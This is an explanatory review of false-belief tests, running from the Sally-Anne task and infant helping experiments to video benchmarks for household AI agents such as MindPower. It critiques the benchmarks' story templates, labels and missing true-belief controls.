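# Testing whether household AI agents notice and correct a person's false belief about where an object is

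## False beliefs, and what changes when the test-taker is a household helper

A false-belief test checks whether an observer can work out what someone else wrongly believes. Psychologists devised the first ones for children in the early 1980s, and AI researchers later turned them into reading questions for language models. Recent versions test embodied agents, which are AI systems that perceive and act in a physical or simulated space, such as a robot in a kitchen or a character in a computer-generated one. In these tests, the agent has to both recognize the person's mistake and help them.

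In a typical scene, a person puts an apple on the kitchen table and goes out. Someone else comes in, puts the apple in the fridge and leaves. The person comes back for the apple and walks over to the table. The agent has been in the kitchen the whole time.

| | Saw the apple go on the table | Saw the apple go into the fridge | Believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Yes | No | The apple is on the table |
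| Mover | No, but found it there | Yes | The apple is in the fridge |
| Agent | Yes | Yes | The apple is in the fridge, and the person thinks it is on the table |

The person's belief becomes false at the displacement, when the mover shifts the apple while the person isn't watching. The false belief becomes visible at the return-and-search event, when the person comes back and looks in the wrong place. False-belief correction means detecting the false belief and resolving it by telling the person where the apple is, showing them, or fetching it.

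Each party's belief about where the apple is depends on what they could see from where they were. Unlike the others, the agent must also keep track of where the person thinks the apple is. It must use its own belief to fetch the apple and the person's belief to predict where the person will walk. Confusing the two is the typical mistake, in both children and software.

### The Sally-Anne test

Premack and Woodruff (1978), writing about chimpanzees, introduced the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others and to predict behaviour from them. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) describes a difficulty that commentators on their paper, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw in testing for this ability. If nobody had moved the apple, an observer could predict that the person would go to the table either by reasoning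 about the person's belief or by knowing where the apple is and expecting people to go where the food is. A correct prediction would therefore be weak evidence that the observer had considered the person's belief. Once the apple is in the fridge, only an observer who uses the person's belief, rather than the apple's actual location, will predict that the person goes to the table.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a task on this reasoning in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play, his mother moves it to a drawer, and the child watching has to say where Maxi will look. In *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) simplified the task into the version that most later work copies. A doll named Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne, another doll, moves the marble to her own box. Sally returns, and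 the experimenter asks, "Where will Sally look for her marble?" The child then answers two control questions, on where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning, because a wrong answer could otherwise just mean that the child had lost track of the marble.

Of 27 typically developing children (average age about four and a half), 23 pointed to the basket on both trials, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children did not. Every child answered both control questions correctly. On the second trial the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket, and the children who failed pointed there. They gave the marble's true location each time, so they were not guessing or favouring one spot.

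Bloom and German accept that passing this test is good evidence of a theory of mind but deny that failing it is evidence against one, because a child must also follow a story with two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the experimenter is asking where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. For software, a pass is less reliable evidence than a failure.

### Not knowing is different from being wrong

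An observer might pass the Sally-Anne test in a simpler way, by noticing only that Sally missed something and applying the rule that people who miss things look in the wrong place. With two hiding places, the wrong place must be the basket, so the observer answers correctly without attributing any particular belief to her.

To detect this shortcut, an experimenter needs an ignorant character, one with no belief about where the object is. Barone, Wenzel and colleagues (2022) included one in a test of 81 children aged about three and four, reported in *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* A hungry toy bear lives in a house with two slides, each ending at a box. The child uses a sieve to try to catch the bear at the bottom of the slide it will use. In the true-belief condition, the bear sees food go into one box and a puppet then move it to the other.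 In the false-belief condition, the bear misses the move. In the ignorance condition, it misses both events. A child who tracks beliefs should expect the bear at the full box in the true-belief condition and at the empty box in the false-belief condition, and should have no expectation in the ignorance condition. A child who tracks only who saw what should treat false belief and ignorance alike.

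The children mostly treated the mistaken bear and the ignorant bear alike. Their first look went to the full box 77% of the time when the bear had a true belief, 43% when its belief was false and 51% when it was ignorant. The last two figures do not differ reliably from each other or from chance. Psychologists still disagree about the age until which children rely on the shortcut. William Fabricius holds that they do so until six or seven. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, reply with a story containing two characters, one mistaken and one correct despite having stepped out. The shortcut gives the right answer for only one of the two, but children who had already passed a false-belief test answered at least 75% of the true-belief questions correctly at every age from four up. Rakoczy and Schidelko allow that children who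 have the concept of belief may still sometimes use the shortcut.

A person who doesn't know where the apple is will open cupboards or ask, but a person who wrongly believes it is on the table will go straight there and won't know they need help until they arrive. A false belief therefore lets the agent predict specifically what the person will do, and sometimes gives it a reason to speak before anyone asks.

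### Orders of belief

Psychologists number the layers when one belief is about another. *Inferring mental states from animated faces in autism* (Gross) gives the usual examples. "I think Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is first-order, and a belief that begins "I think that Anne thinks that Sally thinks" is second-order. AI papers often count differently. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a test of false-belief correction in simulated homes, calls the agent's own view of the world "first-order" and its belief about the person's belief "second-order". *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) numbers levels from zero.

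| What the agent represents | Psychologists | Zhang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The apple is in the fridge | No attribution | First-order | Level 0 |
| The person thinks it is on the table | First-order | Second-order | Level 1 |
| The mover thinks the person thinks it is on the table | Second-order | Not used | Would be level 2 |

Even Baron-Cohen and colleagues used "second-order representations" to mean simply the ability to think about someone's belief. Readers who see a claim that an agent handles second-order belief should therefore check which row it refers to. The apple scene requires only the middle row.

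### From puppet show to quiz

A language model can take the Sally-Anne test when it is written as a story. *FANToM* (2023) traces such story tests back to 2017. ToMi, which Matthew Le and colleagues released in 2019, is among the most used. It consists of short texts in which people enter rooms, move objects and leave, followed by a question about where someone will look or what someone thinks.

ToMi no longer separates good systems from bad ones. In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) scored 100% on it with every model they tried, including some as small as eight billion parameters. The larger GPT-5.4, prompted directly, scored 79.72%. A common failure under direct prompting is what they call perspective leakage, where the model has read the whole story and answers from the true state of the world, as the children who pointed to the pocket did.

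UserHarness prevents this by keeping a separate belief for each character and updating it one event at a time:

Bₜ = Γ(Bₜ₋₁, Oₜ)

Here Oₜ is the part of the event at time t that the character could observe, Bₜ is what the character believes afterwards, and Γ is a set of fixed rules. The belief changes if the character saw a change, and otherwise carries over. In the apple scene, the person sees the apple go on the table, so the person's entry is "table". After the person leaves, the mover moves the apple, but the person doesn't see this, so the entry is still "table". The system answers the question by reading off that entry. Similar rules apply a spoken message only to those who heard it and extend the tracking to nested beliefs.

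Qian and colleagues then replaced the language model with hand-written rules that parsed the stories and answered the questions, and again scored 100% on ToMi. They had refined the rules while looking at the test questions, though not the answers, so the score is weak evidence of how well the rules would handle stories written another way. It does show that a perfect score on ToMi requires only bookkeeping, and they warn that tests of this sort may overstate what models can do. On BigToM, another story test, the rules alone scored only 6.75%.

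Later tests used video, which suits vision-language models (VLMs). These models take images or video together with text and produce text, including plans of action. The footage usually comes from a household simulator, a program that renders furnished rooms, moves characters around in them and records exactly where everything is. Both of the best-known video quizzes use the simulator VirtualHome.

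*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has 134 videos of a person searching for household objects and 600 two-choice questions about them, half on beliefs and half on goals. Its false beliefs are of a different kind from Sally's. In one example, Jennifer is about to open a cabinet that holds chips, a remote control and a bottle of wine. If she has been trying to get a cupcake, she probably thinks there is one inside, since she is opening the cabinet. She is wrong because she guessed badly about a closed container, not because someone moved a cupcake without her seeing. The model infers her belief from her action, whereas in the apple scene the agent can infer the person's belief from what the person saw, before the person has done anything.

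MuMA-ToM adds a second character. Its 900 multiple-choice questions cover 225 interactions and are split equally among beliefs about the world, social goals (helping, hindering or acting independently) and beliefs about another person's goals. In one interaction, John asks Mary where the beer is, she sends him to the coffee table, and he finds it there. The test-taker must work out where Mary was least likely to believe the beer was, assuming she was trying to hinder him. The answer is the coffee table. Such questions take some thought, but people answer them nearly perfectly.

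Both quizzes are still in use, and *Who Knows What* (2026) reports results on each. Rules can also answer most of their questions without a model. When Qian and colleagues supplied the scenes as text, their rules alone scored 91.33% on MMToM-QA and 93.67% on MuMA-ToM. GPT-5.4 on its own scored 48.67% on MMToM-QA, which is about chance. The text stated who was where and what they could see, which is the hard part to work out in a real kitchen. Zhang and colleagues point out that the clips in these quizzes stop before the person comes back to search, so there is no opportunity to help.

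### Predicting someone and acting on the prediction

Answering such questions correctly demonstrates *literal* theory of mind, which Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) define in *Position* as the ability to predict another agent's behaviour. They distinguish it from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent. They measure the literal kind by the distance between predicted and actual actions. They measure the functional kind by regret, which is the total reward the model would have earned over all rounds with the best possible response to its particular partner, minus the total it did earn.

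They argue that existing tests are "broken" because they measure only the literal kind, and readers are left to assume the functional kind. That assumption is fairly safe with people, since someone who knows that Sally will go to the basket will use that knowledge when dealing with her. It is not guaranteed to hold for a language model, which may produce its prediction and its action through unrelated processes.

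Their demonstration is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays the same move for 100 rounds. Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent's move 96.8% of the time. If it had played the winning move against each prediction, it would have lost 0.048 points per round relative to perfect play. It actually lost 0.971, compared with 1.0 for choosing at random. A later model, Llama-3 70B, did worse than a simple learning algorithm even when it was told the opponent's next move and the algorithm had to discover the pattern.

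These models are old and the game is very small. A newer model, a distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, played almost perfectly against the same opponents (a loss of 0.074 per round) but predicted their moves correctly only 63.7% of the time. The gap between predicting and playing therefore varies between models and can run in either direction. A prediction quiz would have overstated how well the first model plays and understated how well the distilled one does. This supports the narrower claim that a prediction score cannot stand in for a playing score, or the reverse. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the mismatch a "knowing-doing gap". Results from this game cannot establish whether household agents have it too.

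Riemer and colleagues concede that literal theory of mind is enough where a person only wants an insight and will make the decision alone, but a household helper is not in that position. They also say that a task tests functional theory of mind only if the best response to one partner does badly with another. A kitchen task fails this test if announcing where the apple is counts as correct whatever the person believes, because an agent can then score full marks by announcing it to everyone.

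### What the helper has to do

Children show something like the functional kind early. In a 1996 study by Daniela O'Neill, which Bloom and German describe, two-year-olds watched a toy go onto a high shelf, with a parent either present or absent. Asking for help later, they named the toy and gestured towards the shelf more often if the parent had missed the event. Nobody had put a question to them about what the parent knew. (Ignorance would explain the parent's need as well as a false belief would, so the study does not separate those two.)

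Nobody asks the agent in the apple scene a question either, so it has to do four things that a quiz does for the test-taker or leaves out.

1. It has to notice the mismatch unprompted. A quiz names the person and the object. In a kitchen, a dozen things may have moved since the person went out.
2. It has to judge whether the mismatch matters. If the person has come back for their phone, their mistaken belief about the apple is harmless, and a remark about it is a nuisance.
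3. It has to choose an act. Saying "it's in the fridge" is enough for most adults, but not for a small child who cannot open the door.
4. It has to carry the act out. For a VLM in a simulator that means writing a sequence of commands such as *open (fridge)*, in a workable order and aimed at where the apple is, not at where the person thinks it is.

A failure at any of the first three can produce the same behavior. An agent that stands still while the person searches the table may have missed that the object was moved, or tracked the move but mixed up who believed what, or understood everything and judged that correcting the person was not its role.

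## How the test scenes are built

MindPower, the test by Zhang and colleagues that includes the apple scene, contains 590 short scenes from simulated homes. Each pairs a video with a written answer describing what a good helper would notice, conclude and do. In 390 scenes, the task is to correct a person's false belief. The other 200 test what Zhang and colleagues call implicit goal inference and completion, where the person needs something but hasn't said so. For example, someone lays a carrot on a cutting board and then starts looking around, probably for a knife.

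Of the scenes, 113 have one character, 373 have two and 104 have three. Zhang and colleagues don't split these figures by task, but the false-belief scenes very probably all have two or three characters. Of the 200 implicit-goal scenes, 17 involve people with special needs, 96 depend on what household objects do or go with, and 87 depend on dialogue, which needs at least two people. The special-needs and object scenes add up to 113, the same as the number of one-character scenes. The false-belief plot also needs at least two people, since someone has to move the object while the other person is away.

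### Placement, displacement and search

The false-belief scenes have three stages: an object is placed, someone moves it, and a person returns and searches for it. In MindPower's version of the apple scene, David moves the apple, and Alice, who has the false belief, walks around when she comes back.

Zhang and colleagues correctly object that some MuMA-ToM scenes stop before any search. In one, David leaves a book on a bedroom desk, Sarah moves it to a coffee table, and the clip ends without David coming back for it. The question is whether Sarah thought David wanted the book on the coffee table, not where David thinks it is.

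Other earlier videos, including all those in MMToM-QA, do show people searching. In another scene by Shi and colleagues, Kevin asks Jessica where a magazine is, she sends him to a bedroom cabinet, and he finds nothing there. MindPower adds a narrower case, in which a person comes back for something they put down themselves and the test-taker has to respond to them instead of answering a question about them.

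Thirty-seven MindPower scenes are MuMA-ToM scenes with a search added at the end. MuMA-ToM has 75 interactions without speech that suit this well because Shi and colleagues gave the two characters different plans for the same object, so one has to move what the other has put down. Two more MindPower scenes come from CHAIC, an earlier challenge about cooperating with people who have physical constraints.

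### Why the search reveals both the goal and the mistake

Once the apple has been moved, the agent can infer from what Alice saw that she is wrong about where it is. It cannot yet tell whether the mistake matters, because she may not want the apple again.

When she comes back and starts looking, the agent can infer what she wants and what she believes together. Shi and colleagues give a formula for this kind of inference, which they use in their own question-answering system, LIMP. Without the terms for speech and for the other character's moves, it is:

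P(H | a₁, …, a_T) ∝ P(H) · π(a₁ | H) · π(a₂ | a₁, H) · … · π(a_T | a₁, …, a_{T−1}, H)

H is a hypothesis about what the person believes and wants, and a₁ to a_T are the person's actions in order. P(H) is how plausible the hypothesis was before any actions were observed. Each π is the probability that someone with that belief and goal would take the next action.

Suppose the agent has watched Alice put an apple on the table and David take it away. Alice then walks to the table, looks at it, and wanders around the kitchen. This is likely if she wants the apple and thinks it is still on the table. If she wanted the apple and knew it was in the refrigerator, she probably wouldn't walk to the table. If she wanted a glass that is on the table, she would probably pick it up and stop instead of wandering. She could also be looking for her keys, but the apple is the better guess given what the agent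 saw earlier.

Earlier quizzes include part of the answer in the question. Jin and colleagues ask what a person believes given that the person wants a cupcake, or what the person wants given a certain belief. Shi and colleagues also state assumptions about the mental states they aren't asking about. They do this because one action usually fits several combinations of belief and goal. In MindPower, the model has to work out both the belief and the goal.

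Walking around the kitchen is weaker evidence of a false belief than going straight to the table, because someone who simply doesn't know where the object is might also walk around. The written description of the apple scene mentions only that Alice walks around. A reader relying on that description could tell from her search that she wants something, but would need the earlier stages to work out what she wants and where she believes it is.

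The search that reveals Alice's belief also changes it. Once she sees no apple on the table, she no longer thinks it is there and doesn't know where it is. Jin and colleagues test this kind of update with questions in which a person opens a container and closes it without taking anything, and the test-taker must infer that the person wants something that wasn't inside. The MindPower label for Alice's belief is "on the table", which fits the moment she walks in better than the end of the video. She needs the apple either way, but if an agent acts only after she has searched the table, she has already discovered her mistake.

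### From a list of objects to a video

Zhang and colleagues built the scenes from the rooms available in two household simulators, VirtualHome and ThreeDWorld, and the objects usually found in each room. They chose the number of characters and went through a list of objects, each with a starting and a final location. For each entry, GPT-4o wrote a short story from a template.

The instructions to GPT-4o allowed characters only to walk into a room, walk around in it, pick up or put down an object, and open or close one. The stories could not include gestures, facial expressions, thoughts or emotions. As a result, a story never states what anyone believes, and a reader has to work that out from who was where when the object moved.

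Five annotators then removed implausible stories, and the team re-enacted the rest in the simulators. Matching each video to its script took 25 to 35 minutes per scene in VirtualHome and 50 to 70 in ThreeDWorld. Even at 25 minutes each, 590 scenes would take nearly 250 hours. The finished set uses eight home layouts and 16 characters: 13 adults, two children and a wheelchair user.

Shi and colleagues generated the MuMA-ToM interactions automatically. Their program gave each character a goal, an attitude toward the other character and an initial belief about where things were. That belief could be true, false or completely uncertain. A planning algorithm then computed what a character with that belief and goal would do. Automating the process let them produce another 1,030 videos for training.

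The automatic method also ties each character's behaviour to a belief. In MuMA-ToM, a character searches the wrong cabinet because the planner based the action on a false belief about the cabinet. In MindPower, a character searches the table because the script specifies it, and the simulator doesn't record what the character believes. A script can therefore include a search that doesn't follow from the character's beliefs, and some of the sample scripts do.

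#### What the model sees

Each MindPower video has one viewpoint, facing the place where the person's belief conflicts with reality. The team also rendered an overhead view of the whole layout and a top-down view of the room, but used neither in the experiments. Because someone who knew the plot aimed the camera, the task is easier than it would be in a house, where a robot might have been facing the sink when David took the apple.

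Recognizing the object can still be difficult. Shi and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, often failed to identify what a character had picked up if the object was small or partly hidden. When a language model filled in the missing names from accompanying text, the accuracy of the recognized actions rose from 54.4% to 86.6%. The MindPower story templates allow no dialogue, so a model tested on those scenes has no such text to use. If it doesn't recognize the apple in David's hand, it can't detect that Alice's belief about the apple is out of date.

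The model receives all three stages as one finished video and then answers, but nobody carries out the actions it proposes. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) later made the scenes live, so the agent can act while the person is still searching.

### Six layers of labels

Five trained annotators wrote the answer for each scene in six layers. The middle layers come from the belief-desire-intention framework, a standard way of describing an agent's decisions in which beliefs give rise to goals and goals to commitments. Zhang and colleagues give the full answer for the apple scene, which in brief is:

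| Layer | What it records | Label for the apple scene |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What happened | Alice puts the apple on the table and leaves, David puts it in the refrigerator, Alice comes back and walks around |
| Belief | What the agent thinks is true, and what it thinks the person believes | Alice is looking for the apple and thinks it is on the table, but it is in the refrigerator |
| Desire | The agent's goal | Help Alice get the apple, and resolve the mismatch between her belief and the world |
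| Intention | What the agent commits to doing | Take the apple out and hand it to Alice |
| Decision | The plan it chooses | Correct her false belief by opening the refrigerator and giving her the apple |
| Action | The commands it issues | *walk(fridge), open(fridge), pick(apple), walk(Alice)* |

The answer has to include both where the apple is and where Alice thinks it is, which most earlier quizzes did not require.

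The later layers overlap a good deal. Intention, decision and action all describe the same errand in increasing detail. The desire layer hardly varies because the prompt requires models to always express a wish to help, so a model taking this test doesn't have to consider whether it should help.

The same prompt contains a solved example with nearly the same plot. David leaves a mug on the kitchen table, Mia puts it in the dishwasher, and David returns and looks around. The answer gives David's belief, the mug's real location and the commands for fetching it. The example shows every model tested with this prompt what kind of mistake to look for, so the test is easier than noticing the mistake in a kitchen without a hint.

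The two answers end differently. In the mug example, the agent closes the dishwasher, walks to David and gives him the mug. In the apple scene, it leaves the refrigerator open and stops when it reaches Alice. The decision layer has the agent giving her the apple, but there is no command for handing it over. This inconsistency matters for scoring because a program that compares commands one by one would not treat these as the same response, though a person would.

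Belief labels can also come from a program instead of annotators. In *BDIQA* (2024), a video quiz also made in VirtualHome, a program tracks the location of every character and object and applies a rule to work out what each character believes at each point. Such a rule would suit false-belief scenes and would label every scene by the same standard. It would be less useful for MindPower's implicit-goal scenes, where someone has to judge that a person with a carrot and a cutting board wants a knife.

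Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o verify the hand-written labels. GPT-4o also wrote the stories and is one of the models they tested. An error it missed while writing a story could easily get past its check too.

### When the agent doesn't know where the object went

In some false-belief scenes, the camera does not show the object's new location. For example, a character takes something out of the refrigerator and carries it to the bedroom while the camera stays in the kitchen. The agent can work out that the object has gone but not where it is.

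Since the agent has nothing to fetch, the labelled response is to remind the returning character that the object has moved. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many scenes are like this.

These scenes separate knowing that the person is wrong from knowing where the object is, which go together in the apple scene. In the bedroom case, the agent has to record the object's location as unknown and still conclude that the person's belief is false. A model that always names a location will make one up, and a model that helps only by fetching will be unable to help. Household robots will often be in this position, since they can usually see only the room they are in.

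The reminder doesn't help the person much, though. It removes their false belief about where the object is without giving them a true one, and someone who has already opened the refrigerator knows that the object is gone. The agent saw who carried it out of the kitchen, so telling the person whom to ask would be more useful, but the label doesn't require this.

It is also unclear how the annotators expressed the reminder in the action layer. Zhang and colleagues list all the high-level actions the annotations can use, and separately list verbs for the program that compares answers. Both lists include walking, opening and switching things on, but neither includes speaking.

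### Problems in the story templates

Zhang and colleagues print the three templates that GPT-4o worked from. All three end with a character going back to the first place where someone put the object. In two of the templates, three characters, A, B and C, each move the object in turn. These two differ only in whether A or B returns to search. The third template has only A and B, and A returns, as in the apple scene.

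Each template includes a sample story about a bottle of perfume. In the three-character version, Jake puts the perfume on the bathroom counter, Sarah moves it to a desk in the bedroom, and Mark moves it to a coffee table in the living room. If each of them was away for the later moves, Jake thinks the perfume is on the counter, Sarah thinks it is on the desk, and Mark knows where it is. This could be a harder test than the apple scene, because the agent would have to track two people's different false beliefs. But for their searches to match those beliefs, Jake has to look on the counter and Sarah has to look on the desk.

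| Story | Who returns | Where they last left the perfume | Where they search | Does a false belief explain the search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three characters, A returns | Jake | Bathroom counter | Bathroom counter | Yes |
| Three characters, B returns | Sarah | Bedroom desk | Bathroom counter | No |
| Two characters, A returns | Jake | Bathroom counter | Bathroom counter | Yes |
| Sample printed with both three-character templates | Mark | Living room coffee table | Bathroom counter | No |

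If B returns, the search makes little sense. Sarah took the perfume off the counter herself, so she has no reason to look for it there. Her false belief is about the desk, and she never goes to the desk in the story.

The sample printed with both three-character templates has a worse problem, because the character who comes back is Mark, who moved the perfume last and knows where it is. One template calls for Jake at this point and the other for Sarah. Mark also "walked back" to the bathroom counter, although he hadn't been in the bathroom earlier in the story. The two-character sample has a smaller slip, presumably a typing error, in that Jake puts the perfume down and someone called Jack comes back for it.

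If the annotators labelled a scene based on Mark's story like the others, they would reward the wrong reasoning. An agent that tracked beliefs correctly would conclude that Mark knows where the perfume is and must be looking for something else, so it would leave the perfume alone. An agent that had only learned that people who wander around want the object that moved would bring him the perfume and get the credit.

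None of the templates has the first character leave the room. In the samples, Jake puts the perfume on the counter and Sarah later walks into the bathroom, with no mention of where Jake is by then. If he is still there, he sees her take the perfume and has no false belief. Alice does leave in the apple scene, so at least some of the finished scenes avoid this problem.

The five annotators may have caught such stories, since their job was to remove implausible ones. But a man looking in a bathroom cabinet isn't implausible in itself, so an annotator would have to keep track of who moved what to see the problem. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many stories the annotators removed, or how many like Mark's remain. Only 104 scenes in the whole collection have three characters, so the problem with the three-character templates can affect at most 104 of the 390 false-belief scenes, or about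 27%.

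## Control scenes that show whether the belief was tracked

An agent can bring Alice the apple without working out what she believes. It only has to know where the apple is and notice that she is looking for something. It could then follow the rule "when someone searches, fetch whatever moved last." This rule is belief-blind because it ignores what the person saw or thinks, but in the apple scene it leads to the same commands as the labelled answer.

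Zhang and colleagues ask whether a model can still help correctly after a mistake in an earlier layer of reasoning, and answer that it can, "as long as it correctly identifies the final location of the object". A correct action in a false-belief scene is therefore hardly any evidence that the agent tracked a belief.

On MindPower, the rule fails when a person with a carrot and a cutting board wants a knife that nobody has moved, and when the camera never showed the object's new location. But Zhang and colleagues describe no scene designed to bring back someone who saw the object move, so the rule gives the right errand whenever the new location is in view.

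The obvious remedy is a true-belief control, a matched scene in which the person saw the move, so the same behaviour calls for a different response. Developmental psychologists included one when they began testing infants with helping tasks, and they have argued ever since about whether it works.

### Helping a man open a box

Earlier studies measured how long infants looked at a scene, but critics replied that a long look might only mean that the infant had noticed something odd. In *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*, Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) tested infants through their actions instead.

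The child sat facing two lidded boxes. While a man was out of the room, his assistant taught the child to lock and unlock the boxes with a wooden pin. The man came back with a toy caterpillar, played with it and put it in one of the boxes. In the false-belief condition, he then went to fetch his keys, and the assistant moved the caterpillar to the other box while he was away. In the true-belief condition, he stayed and watched her move it, murmuring "Aha". In both conditions, he then tugged at the box he had first used, which was now empty and locked. When it didn't open, he sat down between the boxes looking puzzled. The child could then go to either box.

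If the man missed the move, he presumably wants his caterpillar, so the helpful thing is to get it out of the other box. If he watched the move, he knows the box he is tugging at is empty and must want it open for some other reason, so the helpful thing is to open it for him.

| Age | Children | Man missed the move: child went to the caterpillar's box | Man saw the move: child went to the empty box |
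|---|---|---|---|
| 2½ years | 24 | 83% | 75% |
| 18 months | 50 | 72% | 84% |
| 16 months | 50 | 80% | 56% |

An infant who fetched the toy every time would score 100% in the false-belief condition and zero in the true-belief condition, so the true-belief results provide most of the evidence that infants tracked the belief. The two older groups did well in that condition. The 16-month-olds were at chance, and Buttelmann and colleagues claim only that infants this young "possibly" use beliefs. They also excluded many infants. Among the 18-month-olds, 18 never helped and another 10 helped only with a parent's assistance. Among the 16-month-olds, 26 never helped and another 22 needed a parent's assistance. Adding back the parent-assisted infants did not change the pattern.

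Buttelmann and colleagues think the children understood that the man had a false belief about where the toy was, not merely that he didn't know. A child who imagined him with "a blank thought bubble" would have no reason to connect his tugging with the toy, and would just help him with the box, as most children did in the true-belief condition.

One two-year-old in Buttelmann and colleagues' study told the man where the caterpillar was as he came into the room. When he tugged at the empty box anyway, she opened it for him, treating him as someone who knew where the caterpillar was. The researchers excluded her because she had in effect switched conditions by correcting his belief.

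### Belief, or a game of hide-and-seek

The two conditions differed in more than what the man saw. When he was away, the assistant invited the child to "play a trick" on him and moved the toy with giggles and a "Shh", but when he was present she moved it without sneaking. Allen (2015), in *How to help*, argues that a child who takes the trick for a hiding game will expect the man to come back and look for the toy, and will help him find it without considering what he believes. Seven of the twelve 2½-year-olds in the false-belief condition tried to tell the man where the toy was before or as he went for the box. Allen takes this to mean that they knew what he wanted before he struggled with the lid, which was supposed to be the clue.

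Allen tested 70 children aged three to five. In a repeat of the false-belief condition, 84% went to the toy's box. In a new "clairvoyance" condition, the adult missed the move but came back and tried the box that now held the toy, which she should have thought was empty. Allen reasoned that a child using the adult's belief would conclude that she wanted an empty box and open the other one, but 82% opened the toy's box.

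This result is weaker than it looks. By the logic of the original true-belief condition, an adult who tugs at a box she thinks is empty wants that box open, for whatever reason. In the clairvoyance condition, that box contains the toy, so opening the box she wants and fetching the toy are the same act. Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues, in *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind*, reject Allen's argument on similar grounds, although they share the suspicion behind it. Buttelmann (2017), in *Calling for Careful Designs for the Evaluation of Interactive Behavioral Measures*, adds that the adult's tugging and the toy both drew the children to the same box.

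In Allen's other new condition, the adult had a reason to want an empty box, because she was hiding toys from Oscar the Grouch and came back with her arms full. The share of children choosing the box with toys in it fell to 52% overall, ranging from 88% of three-year-olds to 25% of five-year-olds. So older children use the wider situation to decide what someone wants. Buttelmann objects that this adult had told the children her goal outright, unlike the man with the caterpillar, and that preschoolers' behaviour is weak evidence about infants. He also points to work in which 18-month-olds passed without any trickery, including a test by Buttelmann, Over and colleagues (2014). He proposes running the original task on the original age group twice, with the trick and without it.

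#### A third box

Priewasser and colleagues tested Allen's suspicion more cleanly. They kept the trick and the adult's absence but added a third box that had never held the toy, and the adult tugged at that box when she came back. She has no reason to think her toy is in it. If children infer what she wants from her false belief, they should conclude that she wants something else and help her with the third box. If they decided earlier that she wants her toy, they should fetch it whichever box she tugs at.

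Of the 24 children (aged about one and a half to two and a half) who chose between the toy's box and the box the adult was tugging at, 18 went to the toy's box. Priewasser and colleagues calculate that this result is about 1,300 times more likely if the children chose at random than if they had the preference that Buttelmann's children showed in the true-belief condition. The data were noisy, though. Children tended to choose whichever box stood in the middle, and with three boxes present, their choices did not clearly reproduce the original difference between the adult seeing the move and missing it.

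Priewasser and colleagues propose an alternative explanation, which they call teleology. On this view, young children understand an action through facts about what would be good to bring about, without representing anyone's view of those facts. If it starts raining on a birthday cake, a child can see that the cake needs shelter without considering what anybody thinks. Likewise, the adult was enjoying her toy before she left, so it would be good for her to have it back. Going to any other box is then an error because the toy isn't there, whatever she thinks. The true-belief condition gives the child less evidence that the adult should get the toy back, since a person who sits and watches someone else move a toy may not own it or may have lost interest in it.

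The philosopher Pierre Jacob defends the belief reading in Cognition and Culture's *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?*. He doubts that children could see the empty box as the wrong box without representing the adult's mistake. He also suggests that because children see no reason for her to open the third box, they rely on what they do know, which is that she wants her toy and is wrong about where it is. Priewasser and colleagues reply in the comments under the essay that if children can tell from the earlier play that she will want her toy, they could have told the same in the original experiment, so success there no longer requires a grasp of false belief. That seems right. Jacob may have shown that children could be using beliefs in the three-box task, but the original claim was that they could not help correctly without doing so.

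#### Repeating the experiment

The replications have not settled the question either. Priewasser and colleagues first ran the two-box version on 28 children, with Buttelmann advising on the details. Of the 14 children whose adult had missed the move, 13 directed her to the toy, including two who first opened the empty box to show her that it was empty. In the true-belief condition, only 6 of 14 went to the empty box, compared with about four in five in the original study. So only the false-belief result replicated, and a child who did not track the adult's belief would also produce that result. A conceptual replication with 18-month-olds, 41 in one experiment and 97 in another, reproduced none of the original findings.

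*Actions do not speak louder than words* (Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the helping result as "at least partially replicable" and acknowledges that it may measure an understanding of goals. The study also included a related task in which an adult asks for the object in a box without knowing that someone has swapped the contents, but neither infants nor preschoolers showed any sign of using her belief. *Do infants understand false beliefs?* (Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues) concludes that we don't know yet.

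### Four scenes for a household agent

Whoever is right about infants, the dispute shows what can go wrong with a control. The two versions of a scene should differ only in what the person saw. In both, the person should care equally about the object, it should be equally clear whose it is, nobody should act sneakily, and the person should leave and come back.

*Three-year-olds' theories of mind in actions and words* (Rhodes and Brandone, 2014) matches its true-belief and false-belief versions in three ways. A child had to open one of two doors, each leading to a different box, for an experimenter who was coming back for her toy. The experimenter left the room in both versions, before the toy was moved in the false-belief version and after watching the move in the true-belief version. The move was playful in both, presented as a trick when she missed it and as a game when she watched. She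 also always left on the side of the toy's first box, so a child who just opened the door nearest to where she left would be right when her belief was false and wrong when it was true.

The apple scene can be adapted in the same way. In every version below, Alice puts an apple on the kitchen table, David quietly moves it to the fridge, and Alice goes out and comes back. The agent sees all of these events.

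| Scene | Did Alice see the move? | What she does on her return | Helpful response | Result of "fetch whatever moved last when someone searches" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | No | Goes to the table and looks around it | Tell her where the apple is, or bring it | Brings the apple: right |
| True belief | Yes, before she went out | Goes to the table and looks around it | Help with whatever else she wants there, or ask | Brings the apple: wrong |
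| Different object | No | Lays a carrot on a cutting board and looks around | Bring a knife | Brings the apple: wrong |
| No current need | No | Walks around the kitchen watering the plants | Leave her to it | Brings the apple: wrong |

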